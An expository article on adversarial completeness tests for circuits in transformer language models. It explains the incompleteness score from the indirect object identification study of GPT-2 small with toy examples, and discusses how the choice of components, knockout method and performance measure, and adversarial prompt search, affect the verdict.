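# Adversarial completeness tests for circuits in transformer language models

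## Circuits, knockouts and the indirect object identification task

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers in the field often propose a *circuit*, a small set of the network's components that they claim carries out one task. An adversarial completeness test checks this claim. The tester removes the same components from the circuit and from the full network, compares how well each still performs the task, and searches for the removal that produces the largest gap between the two scores. A large gap suggests that the network uses something the circuit leaves out. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the test together with a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Removing random subsets of that circuit produced only small gaps, but a greedy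 search found subsets whose removal produced large ones.

### Heads, the residual stream and logits

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. At every token position it maintains a long vector of numbers, the *residual stream*, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the stream as a channel through which all the layers communicate and which does no processing itself.

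Two kinds of component write to the stream. An *attention head* moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights that add up to one over that position and the earlier ones, and it "attends" to the positions where its weights are high. It transforms what the stream holds at those positions and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. An *MLP*, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately, so information can travel between positions only through a head. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads.

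After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 1 makes the first token about 2.7 times as likely as the second, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

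Since the outputs add, whatever a head writes can reach every later component. We can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output can feed into another. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) divided five models of two to four billion parameters in two ways. The models had between 234 and 1,188 components when divided into heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when divided into individual MLP neurons. Wang and colleagues used attention heads and specified the token positions at which each head matters.

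### Running a circuit on its own

A circuit is a list of model components, so it has no output of its own. To get an output, researchers run the full model on a prompt and replace the output of every component outside the circuit with a value that lacks the task information. Replacing a component's output this way is called a *knockout*, or *ablation*. Later components receive the replacement values and compute as usual, and the final logits count as the circuit's output. If M is the full model and C is the circuit, then C(x) is the logits that M produces on the prompt x with all components outside C, written M∖C, knocked out.

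The replacement value can be chosen in several ways. *Zero ablation* sets the output to zero, in effect deleting the component. But zero is an arbitrary value. A head may add roughly the same vector on every prompt, and later components may depend on that constant, so zeroing the head can disrupt computations unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy in practice. *Mean ablation* replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. *Resample ablation* replaces it with the component's actual output on one other prompt.

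Mean and resample ablation both delete the information that varies across the reference prompts and keep the information that is constant across them, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The reference set therefore partly determines what the task is. Suppose a model has to complete a sentence with the right name. If every reference prompt also calls for a name, the information that a name comes next survives the ablation, and the circuit only has to choose between names. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model output a name at all.

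A badly chosen reference set can make a knockout test uninformative. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, labels sentences when its prompt contains labelled examples. Their score was the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, which for one kind of label averaged +1.13 in the intact model. When they kept their circuit's 67 heads and replaced every other head's output at the final position with its mean over ordinary text, the score fell to −0.79. The test could not distinguish the circuit from a random set of heads of the same size, which scored −0.83, or from keeping no heads at all, which scored −0.82. When the replacements came from prompts with the same format and the same pair of labels, a slightly larger circuit of 79 heads scored about 0.67, against 0.16 for a random set of about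 that size.

### The indirect object identification task

Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small performs *indirect object identification* (IOI), the task of predicting a sentence's indirect object. For example, the model correctly predicts "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". John is the subject of the second clause and appears twice, while Mary, the indirect object, appears once. A simple procedure for the task is to find all the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

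The prompts come from 15 templates. All have slots for the names, and most also have slots for a place and an object. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every word that fills a slot is a single token, so prompts from the same template align position by position. Each template has two versions, one with the indirect object first ("Mary and John") and one with the subject first ("John and Mary"), so the model cannot succeed by always picking the name in the same position.

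To score the model, Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the correct one. Over more than 100,000 prompts, this *logit difference* averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the correct name has the higher logit 99.3% of the time. On a prompt with a difference of 3.56, "Mary" is about 35 times as likely as "John". The logit difference compares only the two names, so it doesn't measure how much probability goes to other words. The correct name gets 49% of the probability on average, and much of the rest goes to words other than the two names.

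For the knockouts, the team used mean ablation over a second set of prompts, the ABC distribution, which fills the same templates with three unrelated names. In a prompt such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", nobody is the obvious recipient. The team had first tried averaging over the IOI prompts themselves, but knocking out the heads that detect repetition then had little effect. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so that average obscures *which* name occurs twice but preserves the fact *that* one does. They computed each average within a single template because the same token position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

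### The 26-head circuit

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the logits. They replaced one head's output with its output on an ABC prompt, let the change propagate only along chosen paths through the model, and measured how much the logit difference changed. They first identified the heads with a large direct effect on the logits, then the heads that influence those, and so on. The result is a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. (The conference abstract for *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 heads; the full text and its table of heads give 26.) In the table below, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero, and the examples refer to the sentence about Mary and John.

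| Class | Heads | What the heads do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has occurred already |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads recorded |
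| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally, and take over name moving when the name movers are knocked out |

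The evidence for these roles is uneven, but it is good for the name movers. On average, they place an attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. When Wang and colleagues applied each head's copying operation directly to names, the input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues are more tentative about the duplicate token and induction heads, and list checks they did not have time to run. They speculate that the negative heads, which work against the right answer, hedge the prediction, which would reduce the loss during training when the model is confidently wrong.

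All 26 components are heads, and the MLPs run normally in every experiment on the circuit. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP after the first, the logit difference dropped to −1.1, so the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The circuit is therefore a claim about which heads matter when the MLPs are working. It covers only 1.1% of all head-position pairs, counting each head only at the token positions where it plays its part.

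### Faithfulness and the problem of parallel paths

The obvious check on a circuit is to run it alone and see whether it does the task as well as the full model. F(C) is the circuit's logit difference averaged over IOI prompts, and F(M) is the same average for the full model. *Faithfulness* is how close the two are, and Wang and colleagues measure it as |F(M) − F(C)|, where smaller is better. For the 26-head circuit the gap is 0.46. The full model's average is 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the performance with the other 118 heads knocked out. This figure is an average, and Miller and colleagues found that on many individual prompts the circuit recovers a much larger or smaller share of the model's logit difference.

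High faithfulness shows that a circuit's components are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that they are the only ones the model uses. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model containing two identical, separate paths, C₁ and C₂. Each path can do the whole task alone, so the model succeeds if at least one of them produces the answer (a logical OR). If a researcher finds only C₁ and knocks out C₂, C₁ still produces the right answer on every prompt, as the full model does, so the circuit is perfectly faithful even though it omits half of the mechanism.

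Faithfulness does reveal many other omissions. If the two paths each added 1.78 to the logit difference, a circuit with only one of them would score 1.78 where the model scores 3.56. If the model needed both paths at once (an AND), a circuit with only one would fail. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this to circuits that combine ANDs, sums and ORs. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every input to each AND and each sum, but only one input to each OR, which can be any of them.

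The usual ways of finding circuits tend to produce this omission. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes what happens when a researcher knocks out two components in an OR arrangement one at a time. Knocking out either one alone changes nothing, because the other still works, so both look irrelevant. A search that discards components as it goes will remove whichever path it tries first and then keep the other, since the task now depends on it. Chen and colleagues note that a preference for small circuits also encourages this omission, because dropping one path makes the circuit smaller without reducing its faithfulness.

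In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues scored their 26-head circuit and a naïve 13-head circuit, which has no backup or negative name movers and fewer of the repetition-detecting heads. The naïve circuit's faithfulness gap is 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. Anyone choosing on faithfulness alone would take the naïve circuit and have no reason to suspect that the backup heads exist.

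In the imaginary model, knockouts distinguish a partial circuit from a whole one. Knocking C₁ out of the circuit leaves nothing that can do the task, but knocking it out of the full model leaves C₂, which still gives the right answers. If C₁ were the entire mechanism, the full model would fail without it.

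## The incompleteness score

Wang and colleagues turned this comparison into a general criterion. For any subset K of the circuit's components, it uses the gap between the circuit's score and the full model's once both have lost K:

incompleteness score of K = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

A circuit is *complete* if this number is small for every K ⊆ C. The circuit therefore has to match the model both when the two are intact and after the tester knocks out any subset of the circuit's parts from both. K can be empty, one head, a few heads from different classes, or the entire circuit.

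### What runs in each term

For F(M∖K), the tester knocks out K and lets everything else run. For F(C∖K), the tester also knocks out everything outside the circuit. Suppose K is the three name movers of the IOI circuit. In the full model, 3 heads are then off and the other 141 work normally. In the circuit, 121 heads are off (the three name movers plus the 118 heads that were never part of the circuit) and 23 work normally. (These counts are of whole heads and ignore token positions.)

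K is off in both runs, so the runs differ only in the components outside the circuit, which are on in the full model and off in the circuit. A gap between the two terms therefore means that those components affect the score when K is off.

K contains only components from the circuit, so the tester can run the test without knowing which outside components matter. In the imaginary two-path model, knocking out C₁ was enough to expose C₂.

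Chen and colleagues write the incompleteness score with a general distance D between the outputs of the two damaged networks. The difference between the networks' average logit differences is one possible choice of D.

### A worked example

Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, analysed the criterion with a toy model that contains a backup component. The task has two halves, each worth 0.5, and the intact model scores F(M) = 1. Component A does one half, and either B₁ or B₂ can do the other. B₁ suppresses B₂, so B₂ works only when B₁ is removed.

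A researcher who observes the intact model will see that A and B₁ are active and propose the circuit {A, B₁}. This circuit has only four subsets, so we can test all of them.

| K | Working in the circuit | F(C∖K) | Working in the full model | F(M∖K) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ∅ | A, B₁ | 1 | A, B₁ | 1 | 0 |
| {A} | B₁ | 0.5 | B₁ | 0.5 | 0 |
| {B₁} | A | 0.5 | A, B₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
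| {A, B₁} | nothing | 0 | B₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With K = ∅, the circuit and the model do both halves of the task. Omitting B₂ from the circuit makes no difference because B₂ is also off in the model, where B₁ suppresses it.

Knocking out A stops both networks from doing the first half of the task, because no other component of the model can do it. B₁ still does the second half in both, so both scores fall to 0.5.

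Knocking out B₁ leaves the circuit with only A, so its score drops to 0.5. The full model's score stays at 1 because B₂ is no longer suppressed and takes over.

Removing both components leaves the circuit empty, so it scores 0. The full model loses A's half, with nothing to replace it, but B₂ still does the other half. The gap is again 0.5 and again comes entirely from B₂.

The circuit {A, B₂} gets the same four scores, although B₂ does nothing in the intact model. Running this circuit means knocking out B₁, which activates B₂, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. Knocking out B₂ then lowers the circuit to 0.5 but leaves the model at 1, because the model uses B₁ instead. The incompleteness score therefore shows that either B₁ or B₂ is missing from the circuit, but not which one the model ordinarily uses.

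Only {A, B₁, B₂} scores 0 for every K, and it does so trivially because it is the whole model, and the two terms are equal whenever C = M. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) similarly notes that the full model is technically necessary and sufficient for everything it does. A researcher could therefore pass any completeness test by putting every component into the circuit. Wang and colleagues guard against this with a separate criterion, *minimality*, which requires each component of the circuit to make a real difference to the circuit's score, at least after the tester has knocked out some of the others.

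### Faithfulness as a special case

When K is empty, the incompleteness score is |F(C) − F(M)|, which is the faithfulness gap. An unfaithful circuit therefore fails the completeness criterion without a test of any other K. Niels and Iván consider this overlap between the two criteria a flaw in the definition. In the toy model, the circuit {B₁, B₂} fails this way because F is 0.5 for the circuit and 1 for the model. The 26-head IOI circuit has a score of 0.46 when K is empty, so it can pass only if the threshold is higher than that.

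The faithfulness gap also carries over into the other scores. Write d(C) for the performance that the circuit loses when the tester knocks out K, and d(M) for what the full model loses. Then

F(M∖K) − F(C∖K) = [F(M) − F(C)] + [d(C) − d(M)]

The first bracket is the signed gap between the intact networks. The second is the extra damage that removing K does to the circuit. In the toy example, the first bracket is 0, and the second is 0.5 − 0 for K = {B₁}.

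When the first bracket isn't zero, the two brackets can cancel. The IOI circuit scores about 3.10 intact and the model 3.56. Suppose knocking out some K lowered the circuit's score by 1.00 and the model's by 1.46. Both would end at 2.10 and the incompleteness score would be 0, even though the knockout hurt the model much more than the circuit. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), which applies the criterion to larger models, describes a complete circuit as one where removing K has a comparable impact on the circuit and on the model. The formula instead compares the scores left after the knockout, which in general is equivalent to comparing impacts only if the intact circuit is perfectly faithful. Reporting the score for K = ∅ beside the others lets readers separate the initial gap from the difference in impact.

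### Reading the scatter plot

Wang and colleagues plot one point for each K they tried, with the circuit's score, F(C∖K), on the horizontal axis and the model's score, F(M∖K), on the vertical axis. They also draw the line y = x. A point's vertical distance from this line is the incompleteness score for that K, so the points of a complete circuit all fall close to the line. In the toy example, the points for ∅ and {A} are (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), both on the line. The points for {B₁} and {A, B₁} are (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5), both above it.

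The score uses the absolute value of the gap, so it loses the sign, but the plot shows it. A point above the line means that the full model performs better than the circuit when K is removed from both. Something outside the circuit is helping with the task, either a backup component that has just taken over or a parallel path that was active throughout. A point below the line means that the circuit performs better, so the components outside it are, on balance, reducing the model's performance.

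*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* contains examples of both. In its entity-tracking task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of them. One of the models is Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic. Its circuit has 175 heads in four groups, and the performance measure F is accuracy. Without the 68 heads that fetch the object's name, the circuit gets 21% of prompts right and the full model 41%, so the point lies well above the line. Without the 40 heads that detect the object's position, the circuit gets 11% and the model 6%, so the point lies slightly below it.

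That last pair also shows why a point's position along the line matters. Chance accuracy on this task is 14%, so the knockout has ruined both networks, and two ruined networks will have similar scores whatever the circuit leaves out. A point near the top right of the line is better evidence for the circuit, because both networks still work there and their scores are still similar.

Points below the line can occur even when K is empty. Gao and Gao eventually enlarged their circuit for in-context learning to 189 heads. Run alone, it outscored the intact model by 0.89 on one kind of label and by 1.26 on the other, while the intact model scored 0.55 and 1.14. They trace this to the late-layer heads they had left out, which on balance push against the correct answer. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, since hardly anything that *supports* the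 answer is missing there. The circuit fails badly by Wang and colleagues' formula, because the absolute value treats a surplus like a shortfall. I think it is reasonable to count this circuit as incomplete, since components that reliably lower the score are also part of how the model arrives at its output.

These readings assume that a higher F means better performance. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses prompts that teach a model off-by-one addition, with examples such as "1+1=3", and defines F as the logit of the ordinary sum minus the logit of the off-by-one answer. A high F there means the model is failing at the new task, so a point above the line would mean that the circuit does better than the model.

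### One bad subset and many good ones

The criterion requires a small score for every K, so a single K with a large score refutes completeness. In the toy example, K = {B₁} is enough to do so. A small score shows only that the K tested is not a counterexample, so a researcher would have to try every subset to prove completeness by testing.

Removing components one at a time can fail to reveal that a circuit is incomplete. The toy example can be extended so that any one of B₁, B₂ and B₃ can do a whole task worth 1, with {B₁, B₂} as the circuit. For three of the four possible choices of K (∅, {B₁} and {B₂}), both the circuit and the model keep at least one working component, so both score 1 and the gap is 0. Only K = {B₁, B₂} reveals that B₃ is missing, because the circuit then scores 0 and the model scores 1.

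Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a similar problem with minimality. Their toy network combines its components' outputs by exclusive-or, so two equal signals cancel. One circuit in it has a component that gives the right answer alone and two others that carry identical copies of an irrelevant input. Knocking out any one of the three breaks the circuit, so all three look essential, but the circuit still works if both copies are knocked out together.

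A circuit of n components has 2ⁿ subsets. The IOI circuit has 26 heads and therefore 67,108,864 subsets, each of which requires two averages over prompts. At one subset per second, scoring them all would take a little over two years. A hundred machines could finish in about eight days, but each additional component doubles the number of subsets. The entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B has 72 heads and about 4.7 × 10²¹ subsets, which would take about 150 trillion years at the same rate. Wang and colleagues judged the search intractable even for their own IOI circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) also treats exhaustive scoring of component sets as infeasible for real models.

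In practice, researchers test only some subsets and report the largest score they find. This is a lower bound on the worst score, because an untested K may score higher. A search that misses such a K makes the circuit look more complete than it is, so a low maximum is stronger evidence of completeness when the search is more thorough.

Mathematical proof can sometimes replace enumeration. Hadad and colleagues used a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output, to prove that circuits in vision models stay within a chosen tolerance δ of the full model on every input in a continuous region. These guarantees cover inputs and the replacement values for components outside the circuit, but not different choices of K, so they don't establish completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense.

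### How small is "small"?

Wang and colleagues require the score to be small but set no threshold. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* doesn't state one either, but its verdicts imply a rough range. It calls the Goat-7B circuit nearly complete except for the name-fetching heads, where the gap in accuracy is 0.20, compared with 0.05 or less for the other three groups. The intact model's accuracy is 0.82, so a gap of 6% of the model's performance counted as small and one of 24% did not.

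The simplest explicit rule is to cap the score at some fraction of F(M). This makes circuits for different tasks roughly comparable. For example, the IOI circuit's faithfulness gap is 13% of F(M). But the fraction is easy to interpret only if a network that can't do the task scores about 0. This is true of the logit difference between two names, where 0 means no preference, but not of accuracy on a task where guessing gets 14%.

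An alternative is to divide by F(M) − F(∅), the distance between the intact model and the model with every candidate component knocked out. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this denominator for its circuit metrics, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same kind of scale. F(∅) depends on the knockout method, so the result does too. In Gao and Gao's experiments, where the intact model scored about 1.13, F(∅) was −0.82 when the replacement values came from ordinary text and about 0.19 when they came from prompts with the same format and labels. A gap of 0.5 would be 26% of the distance in the first case and 53% in the second.

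Researchers can also compare the circuit with a baseline. Wang and colleagues ran their circuit and their naïve circuit through the same kinds of knockout. This comparison doesn't need an absolute threshold, but it can show only that one circuit is more complete than the other, and both may be missing a great deal.

A random set of heads is a weak baseline because it is usually unfaithful, so it already has a large score at K = ∅. Beating it is little evidence that a circuit includes backups or parallel paths. The naïve circuit is a stronger baseline because it is more faithful than the 26-head circuit. If it does worse than the 26-head circuit on some K, the difference must come from how the two circuits respond to the knockout.

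Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, show how to make such standards explicit. Their tests don't search over subsets, so they don't measure completeness as defined here, but a completeness test could borrow their methods. In one test, they draw 100 random circuits to test, at a significance level of 0.05, whether the proposed circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. Larger random circuits make the comparison harder. The IOI circuit still did better than random circuits that were 90% of the full model's size.

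Shi and colleagues also use a stricter test, with a tolerance instead of a baseline. If a circuit were equivalent to the model, each should outscore the other on about half of all prompts, and the test allows the proportion to differ from one half by up to 0.1. The IOI circuit fails this test with nothing removed from it. However, the test measures how often one network outscores the other, not by how much, so a circuit with a tiny but consistent difference from the model would also fail.

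The threshold has to exceed the measurement error under any rule, because F is an average over a finite sample of prompts. Gao and Gao's 79-head circuit fell short of the intact model by 0.28 on one kind of label, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.50. The intact model scored 0.55, so the true shortfall could plausibly range from a sixth to nine tenths of its performance. The problem grows when a tester tries many subsets and keeps the highest score, because that score tends to be inflated by chance. Scoring the worst K again on fresh prompts removes this bias.

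## Choosing the components, the knockout method and the performance measure

The formula for the incompleteness score does not specify what counts as a component, what value replaces a component's output, or how to measure performance. A tester has to choose all three before testing any subset, and the same circuit can look complete or incomplete depending on these choices.

### Heads, positions and edges

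The simplest unit is the whole attention head. A model has few heads, which keeps the number of subsets down. But a head may do one job at the end of a sentence and another at an earlier token, and knocking out the whole head removes both. Wang and colleagues therefore use a head at one token position as their unit. The name movers, for example, belong to the circuit only at the last token.

This choice lets the test detect positions that the researchers overlooked. Suppose K is head 9.9 at the last token. The full model still runs 9.9 at every other position and the circuit doesn't, so a gap between them can reveal that another position matters. With whole heads as units, 9.9 is off everywhere in both runs, so no such gap can arise. However, using positions makes the search larger when a circuit includes many of them. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so 26 heads make 364 head-position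 pairs. A circuit that included all of them would have more than 10¹⁰⁹ subsets, compared with 67 million for 26 units.

Edges are finer still. Knocking out an edge changes a head's output for only one later component, and every other component still receives the original. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report 11,467 edges between the heads and MLP blocks of Pythia-160m, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt. The circuits contain 400 to 3,600 edges, so even the smallest has about 10¹²⁰ subsets.

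The argument for testing edges is that many circuits are claims about edges, and a test on whole components is too lenient to check them. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that turned up in every one of their extraction conditions. When they kept only those edges, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model. When they kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99. The difference grew with model size, from 0.22 to 0.85. Keeping every outgoing edge lets a circuit use edges that nobody claimed for it, which can hide an omission. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the units that define it, and note that Wang and colleagues defined the IOI circuit by its edges but tested it by knocking out heads.

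Circuits made of units smaller than heads and MLP blocks can vary widely between examples of the same task. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, then measured the share of each circuit made up of units that recur in at least half of the examples. With one discovery method, the median share was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks and 3.9% for individual neurons. A tester working with neurons may therefore have no stable list from which to draw K. The coarser circuits are stable but hardly specific to their task. Knocking out a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than knocking out another task's circuit, so removing these units damages much besides the mechanism under test.

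Whatever the unit, the test can find a missing component only if the tester is willing to knock it out. Wang and colleagues run the MLPs normally in both terms of their score, so no choice of K can show that the IOI circuit is missing an MLP.

### What the original knockout removes and preserves

Wang and colleagues knock out a component by replacing its output with its mean over prompts that share a template but contain three unrelated names. This removes the signal that a name repeats, the position of that name's first occurrence and the identity of the names. It also blurs the place and the object, because these vary within a template. It keeps what the template fixes, such as the grammatical role of each position and the fact that a name comes next.

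Mean ablation limits what "complete" can mean for the circuit. If a head outside the circuit only helps the model predict that a name should come next, the head's mean output still supplies that information when the head is knocked out. The circuit performs just as well without the head, so the score stays small. Zero ablation would expose the omission, but it would also cause damage unrelated to the task.

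Wang and colleagues took the mean over around seven prompts per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness rises steadily as that number grows. This is plausibly because a mean over only a few prompts still contains information about the particular names in them, which can push the output towards a wrong answer.

### How much the details change the result

Miller and colleagues varied several other details of the IOI faithfulness test. They measured faithfulness as the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. The original procedure, which knocks out heads at specific positions and replaces their outputs with mean values, gives 87%.

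| Change to the test | Effect on the share recovered |
| --- | --- |
| Knock out edges instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at specific positions |
| Use outputs from a single prompt instead of means | Lower (statistically significant for heads, not for edges) |
| Knock out at every token position | Consistently lower |
| Test only prompts that name the subject first | Higher than on prompts that name the indirect object first |
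| Average the percentages of individual prompts | Much higher than the percentage of the averages |

Some variants gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. The edge test at specific positions most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described, so its result of well over 100% fits their account poorly. These figures are for K = ∅, but any offset between the intact circuit and the model carries over into the scores for other subsets.

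Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, offer an explanation for this sensitivity. A replacement value can do harm by *deletion*, when it lacks information the model needs, or by *spoofing*, when it inserts misleading information. Miller and colleagues' results for another circuit contain a clear case of spoofing. The model must name which of three sports an athlete plays. When every component's output is replaced with its mean, Pythia-2.8B gets about a third of the answers right, the same as guessing. When the replacements come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it gets none right, because they steer it to that sport.

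To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson use *optimal ablation*, which replaces a component's output with the constant that least damages the model's predictions. The constant contains no information about the prompt, so they attribute any further damage from another fixed or random replacement to spoofing. For the median head or MLP block on the IOI task, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of that under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. By this measure, spoofing causes most of the damage from the usual knockouts.

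This is a serious problem for completeness tests because the circuit run knocks out many more components than the full-model run (121 heads versus three when K is the name movers). Misleading values can accumulate in the circuit run and create a gap between the two runs even if the circuit omits nothing important. Optimal ablation would help, but the best constants depend on which other components are knocked out, so a tester would have to refit them for every subset. Li and Janson consider such refitting intractable for search methods that try many candidate circuits.

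More recent work confirms that the choice of knockout can decide the result. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the same kind of extra edges to a shared core in Pythia-1.4b, accuracy rose by 0.756 under resample ablation, 0.141 under mean ablation and 0.004 under zero ablation. Zero ablation had left the model near chance, so there was little performance to compare. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) also found that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In Llama-3B, one set of heads scored high on faithfulness even though knocking it out did much less harm than knocking out the proposed circuit.

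The choice also affects the search for circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, obtained many different circuits for one task in GPT-2 small by varying the intervention, how scores were aggregated and other settings. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that activation patching made good scores easier to get but produced unsatisfying circuits, while mean ablation led to much more complete ones. Li and Subramani's conclusions, however, held when they repeated their zero-ablation experiments with means. A tester can likewise re-score the worst K with a second reasonable knockout. If its score stays high, spoofing is a less likely explanation.

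### Why both terms need the same knockout

If a tester zeroes K in the full model but replaces it with means in the circuit, the incompleteness score will partly reflect the difference between the two knockout methods. For example, when the circuit is the whole model, it can't be missing anything, so the score should be 0 for every K. Instead, the score will equal the difference in performance between zeroing K and replacing it with means.

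The replacement values for K therefore have to match between the two runs, including the reference prompts, the token positions and the averaging within templates. With resample ablation, both runs should also draw their replacements from the same substitute prompt, since different draws would add noise to the gap. With optimal ablation, the values don't match if the tester fits the constants separately for each run, because K then gets different values in the two terms.

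### Logit difference, accuracy and KL divergence

The logit difference suits the IOI task because it registers partial damage. If a knockout lowers it from 3.56 to 1, the model still gives the right name a higher logit, but by a smaller margin. It also registers components that lower the right name's logit relative to the wrong one's. But it compares only the two names, so a circuit that gives "them" a logit of 17, "Mary" 15 and "John" 12 has a high logit difference of 3, even though its most likely next word is "them".

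Accuracy, the share of prompts on which the correct token gets the highest logit, would count that output as a failure. Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it changes only when the top token changes, so a knockout can weaken a network considerably without affecting its accuracy.

*KL divergence* compares two whole probability distributions. If the full model without K gives token t the probability P(t), and the circuit without K gives it Q(t), the divergence is

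KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

summed over the vocabulary. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. When the model is nearly certain of a token, a divergence of 5 means that the circuit gives that token a probability of about 1 in 150. KL divergence needs no correct answer, and it notices the circuit that says "them". It also counts differences that have nothing to do with the task, such as a shift from "the" to "a", and it doesn't show which network does better.

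KL divergence measures how far apart two outputs are, so it can't directly replace F. It fits the general version of the score by Chen and colleagues, where the tester compares the two damaged networks with each other. Measuring each damaged network's divergence from the intact model and subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. Both could have a divergence of 2 but differ from the intact model in different ways, and the subtraction would give 0.

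### Errors that cancel across prompts

Wang and colleagues average the logit difference over all prompts before subtracting and taking the absolute value. An example with two prompts and one fixed K shows that this order can hide large errors.

| | Circuit without K | Full model without K | Circuit minus model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 0 |

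The incompleteness score is 0, although the circuit is wrong by 3 on both prompts. Averaging the absolute differences on each prompt instead gives 3. This version is never smaller than the first.

The share of the logit difference that the IOI circuit recovers varies widely between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that, even with no components knocked out of the circuit, the middle half of the prompts spans up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent. The outliers arise partly because the share is a ratio, which can become very large when the model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the share is 10,000%, although the gap is only 0.99. Measuring the absolute gap in logits avoids this problem.

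The per-prompt version also has a drawback, because harmless fluctuations no longer cancel and even a good circuit scores above 0. The score for K = ∅ shows how large this background is. A tester can also report the usual score separately for each kind of prompt, such as prompts that name the subject first. This catches errors that differ between the groups while still averaging out noise within them.

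### Searching for the worst inputs

A tester can look for the prompts on which a circuit fails most badly, instead of averaging over prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* with three published circuits: the IOI circuit, a "greater-than" circuit that completes a range of years, and a "docstring" circuit that predicts the next parameter in a description of a Python function. They drew 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 substitute prompts for each task and combined them into a million pairs. On every pair, they ran the circuit with the edges outside it carrying values from the substitute prompt, and computed the KL divergence from the full model's output.

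When the substitute prompt in a pair could mention a different place and object, the IOI circuit's mean divergence was 5.15 and its maximum was 14.64. When the place and object had to match, as in the original dataset, the mean fell to 0.59, but the maximum was still 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The greater-than circuit did far better on the matched pairs, with a maximum of 0.60.

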